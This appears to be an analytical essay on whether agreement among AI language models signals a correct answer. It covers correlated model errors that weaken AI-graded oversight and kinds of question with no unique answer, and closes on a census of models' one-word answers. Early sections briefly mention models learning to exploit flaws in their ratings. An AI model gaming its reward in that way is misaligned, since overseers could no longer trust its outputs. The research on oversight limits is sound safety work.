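# Questions without a unique right answer, and what agreement among AI models shows about them

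## Why agreement between models is taken as a sign of truth

People who can't look up whether an AI language model's answer is right often put the same question to a second model and see whether the two agree. The reasoning behind this check is sound for factual questions, such as the year of a treaty or the sum of two numbers, which have exactly one right answer whether or not anyone knows it. But a request like "Name a tree" has thousands of acceptable answers, and people dispute whether moral questions have a single right answer at all. For questions like these, the check produces agreement rates that look just as convincing but mean something different.

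Developers build language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and it absorbs much of what the writing contains. At this stage, it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. People write example answers for it to imitate and rate its own answers against each other, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model toward answers that score well.

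Post-training needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) points out that such people become hard to find as tasks grow harder, and that a model can then copy the mistakes in its examples or learn to exploit the flaws in its ratings. In one of the paper's experiments, human labels would have held the model back. The task was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the man's. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. A model trained on labels it had generated itself, chosen to be consistent and predictable from one another, reached about 80%, as good as training on the true labels.

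In that experiment the researchers had the true labels and could check answers against them. An overseer, meaning the person or system that must judge a model's answers, often has no such labels. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in particular about AI systems that do safety research, where many tasks lack clear criteria of success and human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. The overseer would like a signal that can be used without an answer key.

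Other models are an obvious way to check a model's answers, since they are cheap to run and plentiful. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists some of the checking jobs that models already do, including grading benchmarks, filtering training text, supplying rewards and monitoring deployed systems. If the two models agree, nobody checks further. The method in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) doesn't require the second model to produce its own answer. It feeds the first model's answer to the second and measures how improbable each word is under the second model. It treats a high score as disagreement, and so as a reason to distrust the answer.

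### The argument and its arithmetic

Engineers used this reasoning long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and a voting rule picks the majority output. If the programs fail rarely and independently, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as programs are added. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) notes that this kind of voting "calls for a single correct output". Unlike voting, a rival design called the recovery block can accept several different correct outputs, because it runs each one through an acceptance test written for the application.

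Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 answers from one model, each with its own written reasoning, and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They argued that many ways of thinking about a hard problem lead to its "unique correct answer", while faulty reasoning is less likely to produce the same answer twice. They restricted the method to problems whose answer comes from a fixed set.

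With separately trained models in place of repeated samples, the argument runs as follows.

1. The question has exactly one right answer. (Call this the unique-answer premise.)
2. It has many wrong answers, and errors scatter over them.
3. The models err separately, so that one model's mistake does not make the same mistake by another more likely.
4. So when two models give the same answer, it is probably the right one.

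Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time, and their errors spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.16 / 10 = 0.016. The two models therefore agree 37.6% of the time, and when they agree, they are right with probability 0.36 / 0.376, or about 96%. If a third model of the same quality gives the same answer, the probability that the answer is right rises above 99%.

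If every error instead falls on one tempting wrong answer, the models are exactly as accurate as before, but they match whenever both are wrong. The share of matches that are right drops to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, which is not much better than trusting either model alone. If a third model agrees, the share rises only to 77%. The 96% therefore comes mostly from wrong answers being scattered, and rather little from the models being accurate.

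Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the same calculation as a baseline. They work out how often two models with given accuracies would match by chance if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, and count only agreement beyond that as evidence that the models are alike. Among the models they tested, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for the argument, because overseers are least able to check the answers of capable models.

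### When a right answer exists and the models miss it

Models often make shared errors, meaning that several of them give the same wrong answer to a factual question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

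True-or-false judgments are the worst case for treating agreement as a sign of truth, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Gorbett and colleagues show that the rate at which two models accept the same false claim equals the product of their error rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between their errors. They tried the obvious remedy of pairing models from different developers. Under one method of reading the models' internal states, this reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, the rate of false agreement rose slightly. In the least favourable comparisons, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

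A single model's agreement with itself is an even weaker signal, since every sample comes from a model with the same habits. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this kind of agreement on graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Even so, agreement had a weak positive correlation with correctness in all twelve of Ding's comparisons.

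Correlated errors weaken the argument without destroying it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same missile-defence program and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. They ran 48 programs written by AI agents on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Yet a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures were traced to places where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Where it was ambiguous, the programs may not have had a single right output.

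The same doubt applies to an older result that seems to support trusting consensus. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option, one marked wrong, on seven of more than 12,000 exam questions. In six of the seven, either the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Where the key was mistaken, the models' agreement was better evidence than the key. But where several options were correct, the models' agreement on one of them could not show that it was the only correct option.

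### A case where agreement tracked accuracy

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested four commercial models that accept images as well as text: Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini. They mostly used the tumbling-E chart, which opticians use for patients who can't read Roman letters. It shows the letter E turned to face left, right, up or down, and the reader says which. They ran each model in a fast and a slow mode, making eight combinations, and collected about 50,000 judgements. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%.

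Without using the answer key, they then took the most common answer for each letter across the whole pool and scored each combination by how often it matched that consensus. The scores had a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy. GPT in fast mode matched the consensus 97.2% of the time and was right 97.0% of the time. The figures for Gemini in fast mode were 44.2% and 43.0%. Self-agreement would have been useless here because, on charts where every E faced the same way, fast Gemini gave all the letters the same label in 96% of trials, and that label was very often wrong.

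Consensus did so well because the chart has a right answer printed on it and the models mostly erred in different directions. Claude's errors leaned toward "down" and those of GPT in slow mode toward "up". Only Grok and Gemini had the same lean, toward "right". On most charts, the most common answer was therefore correct.

The paper notes that on the chart where every E faces right, the models partly share a prior, a tendency to say "right" when in doubt, because that is how an E normally looks. A model that only fell back on this prior would answer everything on that chart correctly and agree with all the others, so consensus and accuracy would coincide for the wrong reason. The paper also notes that each model helps form the consensus it is scored against, which slightly inflates the result. One might add that a correlation over eight points reflects how good each model is overall and does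 not show an overseer whether a particular match is correct.

### When there is no right answer to match

In every failure so far, either the wrong answers were not scattered or the models were not independent. The argument also assumes a unique right answer, which a request to name a tree does not have. Suppose that 70% of models' answers to that request are "oak", 20% "maple" and 10% "pine" (shares invented for illustration). Two models that answer independently with these probabilities will both say "oak" with probability 0.49, both "maple" with probability 0.04 and both "pine" with probability 0.01, so their chance of matching is 54%.

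In general, the match rate is the sum of the squared answer shares, so it measures how concentrated the answers are, not whether they are true. If the "oak" and "pine" answers were swapped, it would stay at 54%. It would fall to 10% if the answers were spread evenly over ten trees, and rise to 100% if every model said "oak". Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove the corresponding point for a single model that reads many redrawn versions of the same chart. As the number of versions grows, agreement approaches the share of the most common answer, whichever answer is correct.

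The overseer's formula doesn't show whether a question has a right answer. Its only inputs are the models' accuracy, taken from an earlier test with an answer key, and the number of wrong alternatives. When two models asked to name a tree both answer "oak", the overseer enters 60% and ten, as before, and gets 96%. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is now the probability that "oak" is the right tree to name, and there is no right tree to name. The overseer can't tell this from the answers either, because they would look the same if the models had correctly identified an oak in a photograph.

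An overseer who distrusts the old accuracy figure and estimates accuracy from the match rate instead does even worse, because they mistake the popularity of "oak" for skill. Under the argument's assumptions, models that match 54% of the time must be about 73% accurate, and their matches must be right about 99% of the time.

Khanbayov and Kurban offer a more careful rule, but it fails at the same point. If no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than a certain fraction of a model's errors, agreement above that fraction guarantees that the most popular answer is correct. But someone has to measure the fraction on questions with a known answer and apply it to questions without one. In their data, the typical threshold was between roughly 67% and 75% on questions where the most popular answer was wrong. "Oak", at 70%, would exceed the lower figure.

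There is some experimental evidence that related signals also fail without warning. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods for getting true-or-false verdicts from a model without labels for the task. The test mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative statements about what ought to be done. A good method would score the mathematics near the extremes and the political statements in the middle, but none did so reliably. Even methods that separated right from wrong solutions well gave the political statements scores about as confident as those for the mathematics. These methods use one model rather than comparing several, and the paper acknowledges that the mixture is artificial. Still, this is the failure one would expect if nothing in a verdict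 shows what kind of question it answers.

Canavan and colleagues class the political statements as "impossible tasks", together with questions that are simply too hard for the model. An overseer needs to separate the two. When a question is too hard, models may share an error, but someone can discover it by checking the Colombian statute book or using a better model. Adding models also helps if their errors differ enough. When no right answer exists, there is no such error to discover. Adding models only estimates the share of "oak" answers more precisely, and making the models perfectly independent doesn't help, since the 54% figure already assumed independence.

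### Aristotle's remark

The idea that there is one truth but many possible errors is very old. Aristotle writes in book 2, chapter 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "it is possible to fail in many ways" but to succeed in only one, which is why it is easy to miss the mark and hard to hit it. He credits the Pythagoreans with the underlying idea that evil belongs to the unlimited and good to the limited.

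Aristotle was writing about virtue, not about agreement between witnesses. The remark supports his view that a virtue lies at a mean between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and foolhardiness, and his definition of virtue follows directly after it. His one way of succeeding can also differ from person to person. Earlier in the chapter (Standard Ebooks' *Book II* has an older translation), he distinguishes the midpoint of a quantity from the mean "relatively to us". If ten pounds of food is too much for a man and two pounds too little, the trainer should not necessarily order six, which may be too little for Milo, the wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

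## Kinds of question that have no unique right answer

In Aristotle's example, a trainer can't say how much athletes in general should eat, but the question has one right answer once he knows that the athlete is Milo. "Name a tree" is different because no fact about the person asking would make "oak" right and "maple" wrong. Neither has a unique right answer as asked, but the reasons differ, and an overseer has to know the reason to judge what agreement among AI models shows.

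| Kind | Definition | Example | What would settle it | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open choice | A request that many answers satisfy equally well | "Name a tree." | Nothing; one can only check that an answer is acceptable | Many |
| Conventional question | A question whose answer depends on what a community does or agrees, and could have been different | "Which side of the road is the right one to drive on?" | Naming the community and looking at its practice | One per community |
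| Ambiguous question | A question with several readings that have different answers | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | Finding out which reading the asker meant | One per reading |
| Underdetermined question | A question on which the available evidence and the rules of good reasoning permit more than one answer | "Which curve produced these three points?" | More evidence, if there is any to be had | Often one true answer, but several reasonable ones |
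| Normative question | A question about what is good, right or ought to be done | "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | Disputed | Disputed |

A question can belong to more than one kind, and a small change of wording can make it factual.

### Open choices

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) distinguishes requests that have many acceptable answers because they leave something out from requests that would have many however carefully they were worded. "Recommend me a good book" leaves out the reader's age, language and interests, and the choice narrows as the reader supplies them. "Write a poem about AI" leaves out nothing essential, but an unlimited number of poems would satisfy it.

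They also count "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" among the queries with several valid answers, since a model can name different winners. An overseer would do better to treat that request as factual, because only one complete list is correct. "Name a Nobel Prize winner from 2025" does have several valid answers, though few.

Whether there are infinitely many prime numbers is a factual question, but a request to prove that there are is an open choice, for which Kirsten and colleagues cite at least 200 known proofs. A proof with a gap in it is still wrong, just as "granite" is a wrong answer to a request to name a tree. Agreement therefore still has some value here, as evidence on the factual matter of whether an answer is valid. If two models both answer "tamarack", an overseer who has never heard the word has some reason to think that a tamarack is a tree, but no reason to think that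 "tamarack" is a better answer than "oak".

### Conventional questions

Most philosophers who write about conventions start from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), even if only to disagree with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) introduces his account with two friends who want to have dinner together. They can go to Luigi's or to Fabio's, they like both equally, and they care only about ending up in the same place, so the problem has two equally good solutions. Lewis thought of a convention as a solution to a recurring problem of this sort, one that people keep following because others follow it.

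His definition has five clauses. Take American drivers as the population and keeping to the right as the regular behaviour. Keeping right is a convention among them if:

1. Everyone keeps right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to keep right.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of behaviour. Here, they would all rather share a side than collide.
4. Everyone prefers that all drivers keep right, as long as all of them, or all but one, already do.
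5. There is an alternative, keeping left, which everyone would prefer all drivers to follow if all of them, or all but one, already did. Nobody can do both at once.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions, such as a driver who strays across the line.

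The fourth clause explains why the behaviour lasts, since a driver who switches sides alone makes things worse for everybody, including themselves. The fifth explains why it is arbitrary, as keeping left would have worked just as well.

"Which side do people drive on in Japan?" is a factual question, and the answer is the left, even though the Japanese could have chosen otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few philosophers would deny that claims about property or the value of money can be true or false, although both depend largely on convention. "Which side is the right one to drive on?" is a conventional question because it doesn't specify a country. The answer differs between Japan and the United States, and there is no further answer about which country is right.

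Critics have attacked nearly every part of Lewis's definition. Margaret Gilbert describes a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, though hardly anyone still follows it. If she is right, watching what people do won't always reveal their conventions. Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that their language is still conventional. People can therefore mistake a conventional question for a factual one, and presumably models trained on their writing can too. Cailin O'Connor thinks arbitrariness comes in degrees, so that "almost everything is at least a little conventional". That seems right, and it means this category has no sharp boundary. An overseer mainly needs to know whether a different answer would have served the community about as well, which is the fifth clause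 of Lewis's definition.

### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguity is common in ordinary questions, and often neither the asker nor the answerer notices it. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had people search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to thousands of real Google queries. More than half of the queries in their development and test sets had several, and in many cases the ambiguity appeared only after some research. One user asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in British cinemas on 16 November. Another asked how many sacks (tackles of the quarterback) the American footballer Clay Matthews had made in his career, but two players have that name, a father with 69.5 and a son with 91.5.

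Some questions have no unique right answer because they are ambiguous, though each reading has one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, found that people agree much more once the reading is fixed. They gave nine crowdworkers pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. One pair was "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Five workers chose "neither" and four chose "contradicts". When the first sentence said that John and Anna were married to each other, all nine chose "contradicts". Across all the ambiguous pairs, fixing the reading raised agreement from 0.12 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

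The workers only seemed to disagree about John and Anna because they had answered different questions. Conversely, two models may agree on 16 November only because both took the question to be about the cinema release, when the user may have meant the premiere.

A question can have several different answers without being ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter definition: a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this definition, since Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all true at once. "How should I organize my desk?" is also not ambiguous, but an open choice with many compatible answers.

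By this standard, Min and colleagues counted too many questions as ambiguous. They marked a question about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine as ambiguous because some answers name a peak, some a state and some a country. Lee and colleagues took 1,679 questions from that data and classed 414 as ambiguous. If their selection is typical, the share of ambiguous questions among ordinary searches is closer to a quarter than to a half, which still leaves many questions that an overseer could get wrong.

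Some questions are ambiguous because a word in them could be judged by more than one standard. In the title question of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), "richest" could refer to a football club's income or its owner's fortune. The paper distinguishes cases like this from vagueness because the possible standards are fairly definite. Once the asker picks one, somebody can look up the answer.

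### Underdetermined questions

Suppose three measurements give the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The straight line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. A fourth measurement there would decide between them, but infinitely many other curves would fit all four points. Most people would bet on the straight line because it is simpler, but the three points alone don't favour it.

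The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a more everyday example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, and buys at least one of each. There are four possible combinations, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples. The person bought one of these combinations, but the total price doesn't show which.

Underdetermined questions are therefore the exception, because they can also be factual. "How many oranges did you buy?" has exactly one true answer, but the question of what to believe on the available evidence may have several right answers. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence ever leaves more than one right answer to that second question.

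Roger White argued in 2005 that a person's total evidence always leaves exactly one rational attitude to any claim, a thesis now known as uniqueness. The attitude can be belief, disbelief, suspension of judgement or a particular degree of confidence. Titelbaum and Kopec trace the thesis to Richard Feldman, whose version is that evidence justifies at most one attitude. White's opponents, the permissivists, hold that some bodies of evidence permit more than one, and a single example would be enough to refute him.

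Jackson and LaFore set out White's main arguments in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*. If the same evidence allowed a person either to believe a claim or to deny it, something other than the evidence would have to decide which they did, and it would probably have nothing to do with whether the claim was true. The person could also switch back and forth at will without learning anything new. Neither forming a belief in this way nor switching at will looks rational.

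Permissivists reply that evidence supports a claim only relative to a person's standards. Two jurors hear the same testimony, but one cares more about reaching true beliefs and the other about avoiding false ones, so the first is convinced and the second is not. Each juror's standards support a single conclusion, so neither picks a verdict arbitrarily or can switch at will. *An Argument For Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016) reports a related reply by Thomas Kelly that White may have shown that one person can't have two rational options, but not that two people must agree.

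In the Bayesian theory of belief, which treats confidence as probability, two people can follow the rules exactly, see the same evidence and still disagree, because they started with different levels of confidence. Suppose one person starts out 50% confident in a claim and another 10%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. The second's go from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. The first person now thinks the claim is probably true, and the second still thinks it is probably false.

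An obvious objection is that the two starting points may not both be reasonable. If there is one best starting point, or one best balance between finding truths and avoiding errors, then the choice of starting point or balance has a unique right answer. I think the dispute is about whether such a best choice exists, and neither side has settled that.

Jackson and LaFore offer an example from science. Palaeobiologists disagree about what the plates and spikes along the back of *Stegosaurus* were for. Some think they regulated the animal's temperature, some that they were for defence, and others that they helped the dinosaurs recognise each other. The researchers share the same evidence and none of them seems irrational. But a defender of uniqueness can answer that researchers should suspend judgement when the evidence doesn't settle which theory is right, and that those who don't have gone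 too far. That answer is plainly correct for the fruit but more debatable for *Stegosaurus*, since science would be slower if nobody backed a theory before the evidence settled the question, though backing a theory isn't quite the same as believing it.

In *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, Tokhadze (2022) improves White's case against permitting both belief and disbelief. In *The Case for Epistemic Options*, Jackson (2026) concedes that most philosophers reject such options but argues that they are fairly common, and that belief, disbelief and suspended judgement are often all permissible at once. If White is right, there is always one correct degree of confidence for an overseer to look for, even when the correct response is "I can't tell". If Jackson is right, two models can differ without either having reasoned badly, and they may agree because they weigh evidence in the same way.

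### Normative questions and faultless disagreement

Some philosophers hold that moral questions have right answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On that view, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is a factual question, however hard it is to answer. Gilbert Harman holds that moral truths come from social convention, so the question would have one answer per society. Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, and in older versions of the view these judgements are neither true nor false. Philosophers therefore disagree about whether normative questions lack a unique right answer, and the table leaves this open.

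A question isn't open to dispute just because it contains the word "ought". "Which train ought I to take to arrive by noon?" is a factual question if only one train on the timetable arrives by then.

Matters of taste show the difficulty most clearly. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully, and neither seems to have made a mistake.

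Kölbel then gives a short proof that this is impossible. Either Matisse is better, and Felicity believes something untrue, or he isn't, and Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

One can accept the proof and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody could ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this ignores a difference everyone recognises. Two people who disagree about how many others are in a room will count again, but if they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume that either has made a mistake. One can also say that Olivia and Felicity only report their own preferences and so don't contradict each other. Kölbel answers with a man who believes on Monday that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after reading up and looking at paintings, he has changed his mind. He now thinks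 the first belief was false, but the second was still true when he held it, so they can't have been the same belief.

His own solution is to change the rule about mistakes so that a belief is mistaken only if it is untrue from the believer's perspective. Perspectives can differ on matters of taste, but not on how many chairs are in the room.

Iacona, in *Faultless or Disagreement*, doubts that any clear example is both a disagreement and faultless, meaning that neither side is wrong, and so thinks there is no puzzle to solve. In one example, two wine experts buy a €100 bottle each, one of Barolo and one of Barbaresco, and disagree about which is better. They soon drop the subject, because each only means "I like this more", so the dispute is faultless but isn't a real disagreement. Then a friend brings boxed wine that cost €0.99 and says that the Barolo is no better. The experts argue with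 the friend, because they mean that the Barolo is better whatever anyone likes. They think the friend is wrong, so this is a real disagreement but not a faultless one.

I find Iacona's account more convincing, since it explains, without changing what truth is, why people drop one argument and pursue the other. It can also explain the case of the man who changed his mind about Matisse, since he presumably meant more by "better" than that he liked the paintings. But on either account, an overseer can't assume that "Is Matisse better than Picasso?" has a unique right answer. Kölbel holds that it can have different right answers for different people, while Iacona holds that it is ambiguous and that on one reading the answer depends on who is speaking.

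Moral questions may not work like questions of taste, such as whether sardines are delicious. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that even someone who believes in objective moral truth can accept that some moral disagreements are faultless, if "faultless" describes how people form their beliefs. Two people might both reason well even though one of them is wrong. Disagreement among careful people about eating meat is therefore poor evidence that the question has no right answer.

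### When no one knows and when there is nothing to know

Nobody will ever know how many words Julius Caesar spoke on the day he died, but the question is factual because he spoke some definite number of them. The oldest puzzle about vague words gives a reason to doubt that every unanswerable question is of this kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* credits the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* presents it as three statements: ten thousand grains make a heap, adding or removing one grain never changes whether something is a heap, and one grain doesn't make a heap. Each seems true. But if someone removes grains one at a time until one is left, the first two statements imply that this grain is still a heap, which contradicts the third.

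Speakers have never settled exactly when the word "heap" stops applying. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902 that such cases were "not uncertain in consequence of any ignorance of the interpreter". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them absolute borderline cases, and contrasts them with relative ones, where the question has an answer but people lack the means to find it.

Not everyone accepts that absolute borderline cases exist. One of the main theories listed in *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) is the epistemic theory, on which the heap ends at an exact number of grains, but nobody can know that number. The question would then resemble the one about Caesar. On the degree theory, "this is a heap" becomes gradually less true as the grains disappear. Supervaluationists consider all the reasonable places to draw the line and count a statement as true only if it is true for every one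 of them. On this view, it is true that the heap ends at some number of grains, but no statement that it ends at a particular number is true.

An overseer doesn't have to choose between these theories. If two models both say that a heap needs at least 100 grains, their agreement isn't evidence for that boundary under any of the theories, because either there is no exact boundary or nobody, including the models, could have discovered it. A model would still be wrong to deny that ten thousand grains piled up are a heap, because that is a clear case.

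### Questions that fit more than one kind

The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet is about the word "planet", since astronomers know Pluto's size and orbit well. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that requires a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto hasn't done. "Is Pluto a planet by the Union's definition?" is therefore a factual question, and the answer is no. "Is Pluto a planet?" is ambiguous because it could refer to the official definition or to an older or rival one.

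Whether the Union chose a good definition is a separate question. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that choices of this kind, about the language of a science, could only be more or less convenient. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam objected that definitions don't stay separate from discoveries. Putnam's example was the Newtonian definition of kinetic energy as half the mass times the square of the velocity, a formula that is false in Einstein's physics. Astronomers could likewise learn something that made the 2006 definition seem poor, so the choice isn't purely arbitrary. But it isn't a measurement either, and a hundred models answering "no" is not evidence about whether the Union should have voted differently.

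"In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" falsely assumes that he won two. No year is correct, but the question does have a right response, which is to say that he won only one. An overseer who counts it as a question without a right answer will miss real errors, such as the factual error two models share if they both name a year. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) checked 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13.

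They also found that models can reject assumptions too readily. With web search on, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96 of 100 false assumptions behind questions about cancer but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. The other models they tested on the same questions also leaned heavily towards rejection. Two models that both reject a question's assumption may therefore be making the same mistake.

A request for the best translation of a poem is partly a factual question. Translating the French word for "cat" as "dog" is an error unless there is some special reason for it, and models that agree on "cat" are probably right. Dozens of versions may still be equally faithful, and the choice among them is open. The request is also ambiguous until someone says what "best" means, because one reader wants the rhyme kept and another wants the plainest sense. Even then, two rhymed versions may differ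 only in matters of taste. An overseer can split the request into these parts and use agreement among models as evidence on the factual part.

Forecasts mix these kinds of question in another way. Suppose that 60% of new restaurants in a city survive for three years. The rate is 40% on one street, and 75% for owners who have run a restaurant before. An experienced owner now opens a restaurant on that street. Statisticians call each of these groups a reference class, and the new restaurant belongs to all three. The narrowest class, restaurants on that street with experienced owners, might contain only two restaurants, too few to give a useful survival rate.

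Anyone will be able to check in three years whether the restaurant survived, but if permissivists are right, the evidence available now doesn't settle what probability to give its survival. In a similar example from Kölbel, Rob judges that Brazil will probably win the World Cup, and Mark denies that a win is probable. They have the same information but started from different probabilities. On the subjective view, which ties probability to a person's own degree of confidence, neither is at fault. If two models both give the restaurant a 60% chance, they may have picked the same reference class. The outcome won't show whether they were right to pick it, since a restaurant with a 60% chance of surviving also has a 40% chance of closing. Testing this takes many such forecasts, to see whether about 60% of them come true.

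## How much models agree when many answers are acceptable

In the invented example, 70% of models answered "oak" when asked to name a tree. When Parikh (2026) put the same request to 105 real language models in *The One-Word Census*, 95% of their answers were "oak".

### The One-Word Census

The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Parikh gave them 96 requests, such as "Name a cheese. Reply with one word only", and repeated each one eight times in separate conversations. Two answers counted as the same only if the words matched, apart from plurals and variant spellings, so nobody had to judge whether they were similar. The October 2026 version of the census contains 78,348 usable answers.

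In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer took at least 80% of the total. "Sahara" made up 99% of the deserts, "hammer" 95% of the tools and "carrot" 92% of the vegetables. In the median category, the most common answer took 58%. A few categories had no clear favourite, such as virtues, where "honesty" led with only 23%. When asked to pick any word, the models said "serendipity" 46% of the time and "apple", the second most common answer, about 5% of the time.

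Because 95% of the answers in the pool are "oak", two answers drawn at random match at least 90% of the time. An overseer who estimated accuracy from that match rate, as in the invented example, would conclude that the models name the right tree 95% of the time.

The agreement persisted when Parikh dropped the one-word limit and took the first tree in each longer reply, with "oak" still leading at 95%. The limit did affect names of people. "Picasso" was the favourite painter in one-word answers, but the longer replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh, whose full name takes more than one word. "Serendipity" made up 49% of the answers from the 87 models from the major developers and only 28% from the other 18, so small models don't explain the agreement either.

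To compare individual models, Parikh used a score called surprisal, which is high when a model gives answers that the other models rarely give. For one answer it is

−log₂ [ (times the other models gave this answer + 1) / (number of their answers + number of different answers) ]

The fraction is roughly the answer's share among the other models, and halving that share adds one bit to the score. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

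Suppose the other models have given 100 answers, of which 95 are "oak", 4 "maple" and 1 "pine". A new model answers "oak" six times, "maple" once and "baobab" once. There are now four different answers, and adding one to the count of each brings the total from 100 to 104. Each "oak" scores −log₂(96/104), or 0.12 bits. "Maple" scores −log₂(5/104), or 4.38 bits, and "baobab" −log₂(1/104), or 6.70 bits. The average over the new model's eight answers is 1.47 bits.

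Actual scores, averaged over all categories, ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. Heavily post-trained assistants from the major developers mostly scored near the bottom. Lightly trained models and models built to play characters mostly scored near the top, but much of their variety came from chance, because a model normally picks its words at random, in proportion to their probabilities. When Parikh asked for the most probable answer every time, WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of all.

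Models that didn't give the most common answer still tended to agree on another one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison.

### Common words and people's first answers

Within a category, more common words tended to get somewhat more answers, but word frequency doesn't account for most of the models' agreement. Parikh checked the answers against a database of word frequencies and found that the favourite was the most common word on offer in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for only 4 of the 828 vegetables. When the models could pick any word, they picked 122 different ones, and "serendipity" ranked 113th among them by word frequency. If models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have taken 12% of answers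 on average, but they took 63%.

People have favourites too. Psychologists asked American undergraduates to list as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh compared the first item on each student's list with the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Among the students, 31% listed "oak" as their first tree and 14% listed "orange" as their first fruit, but the models gave "orange" in 3 of 828 answers.

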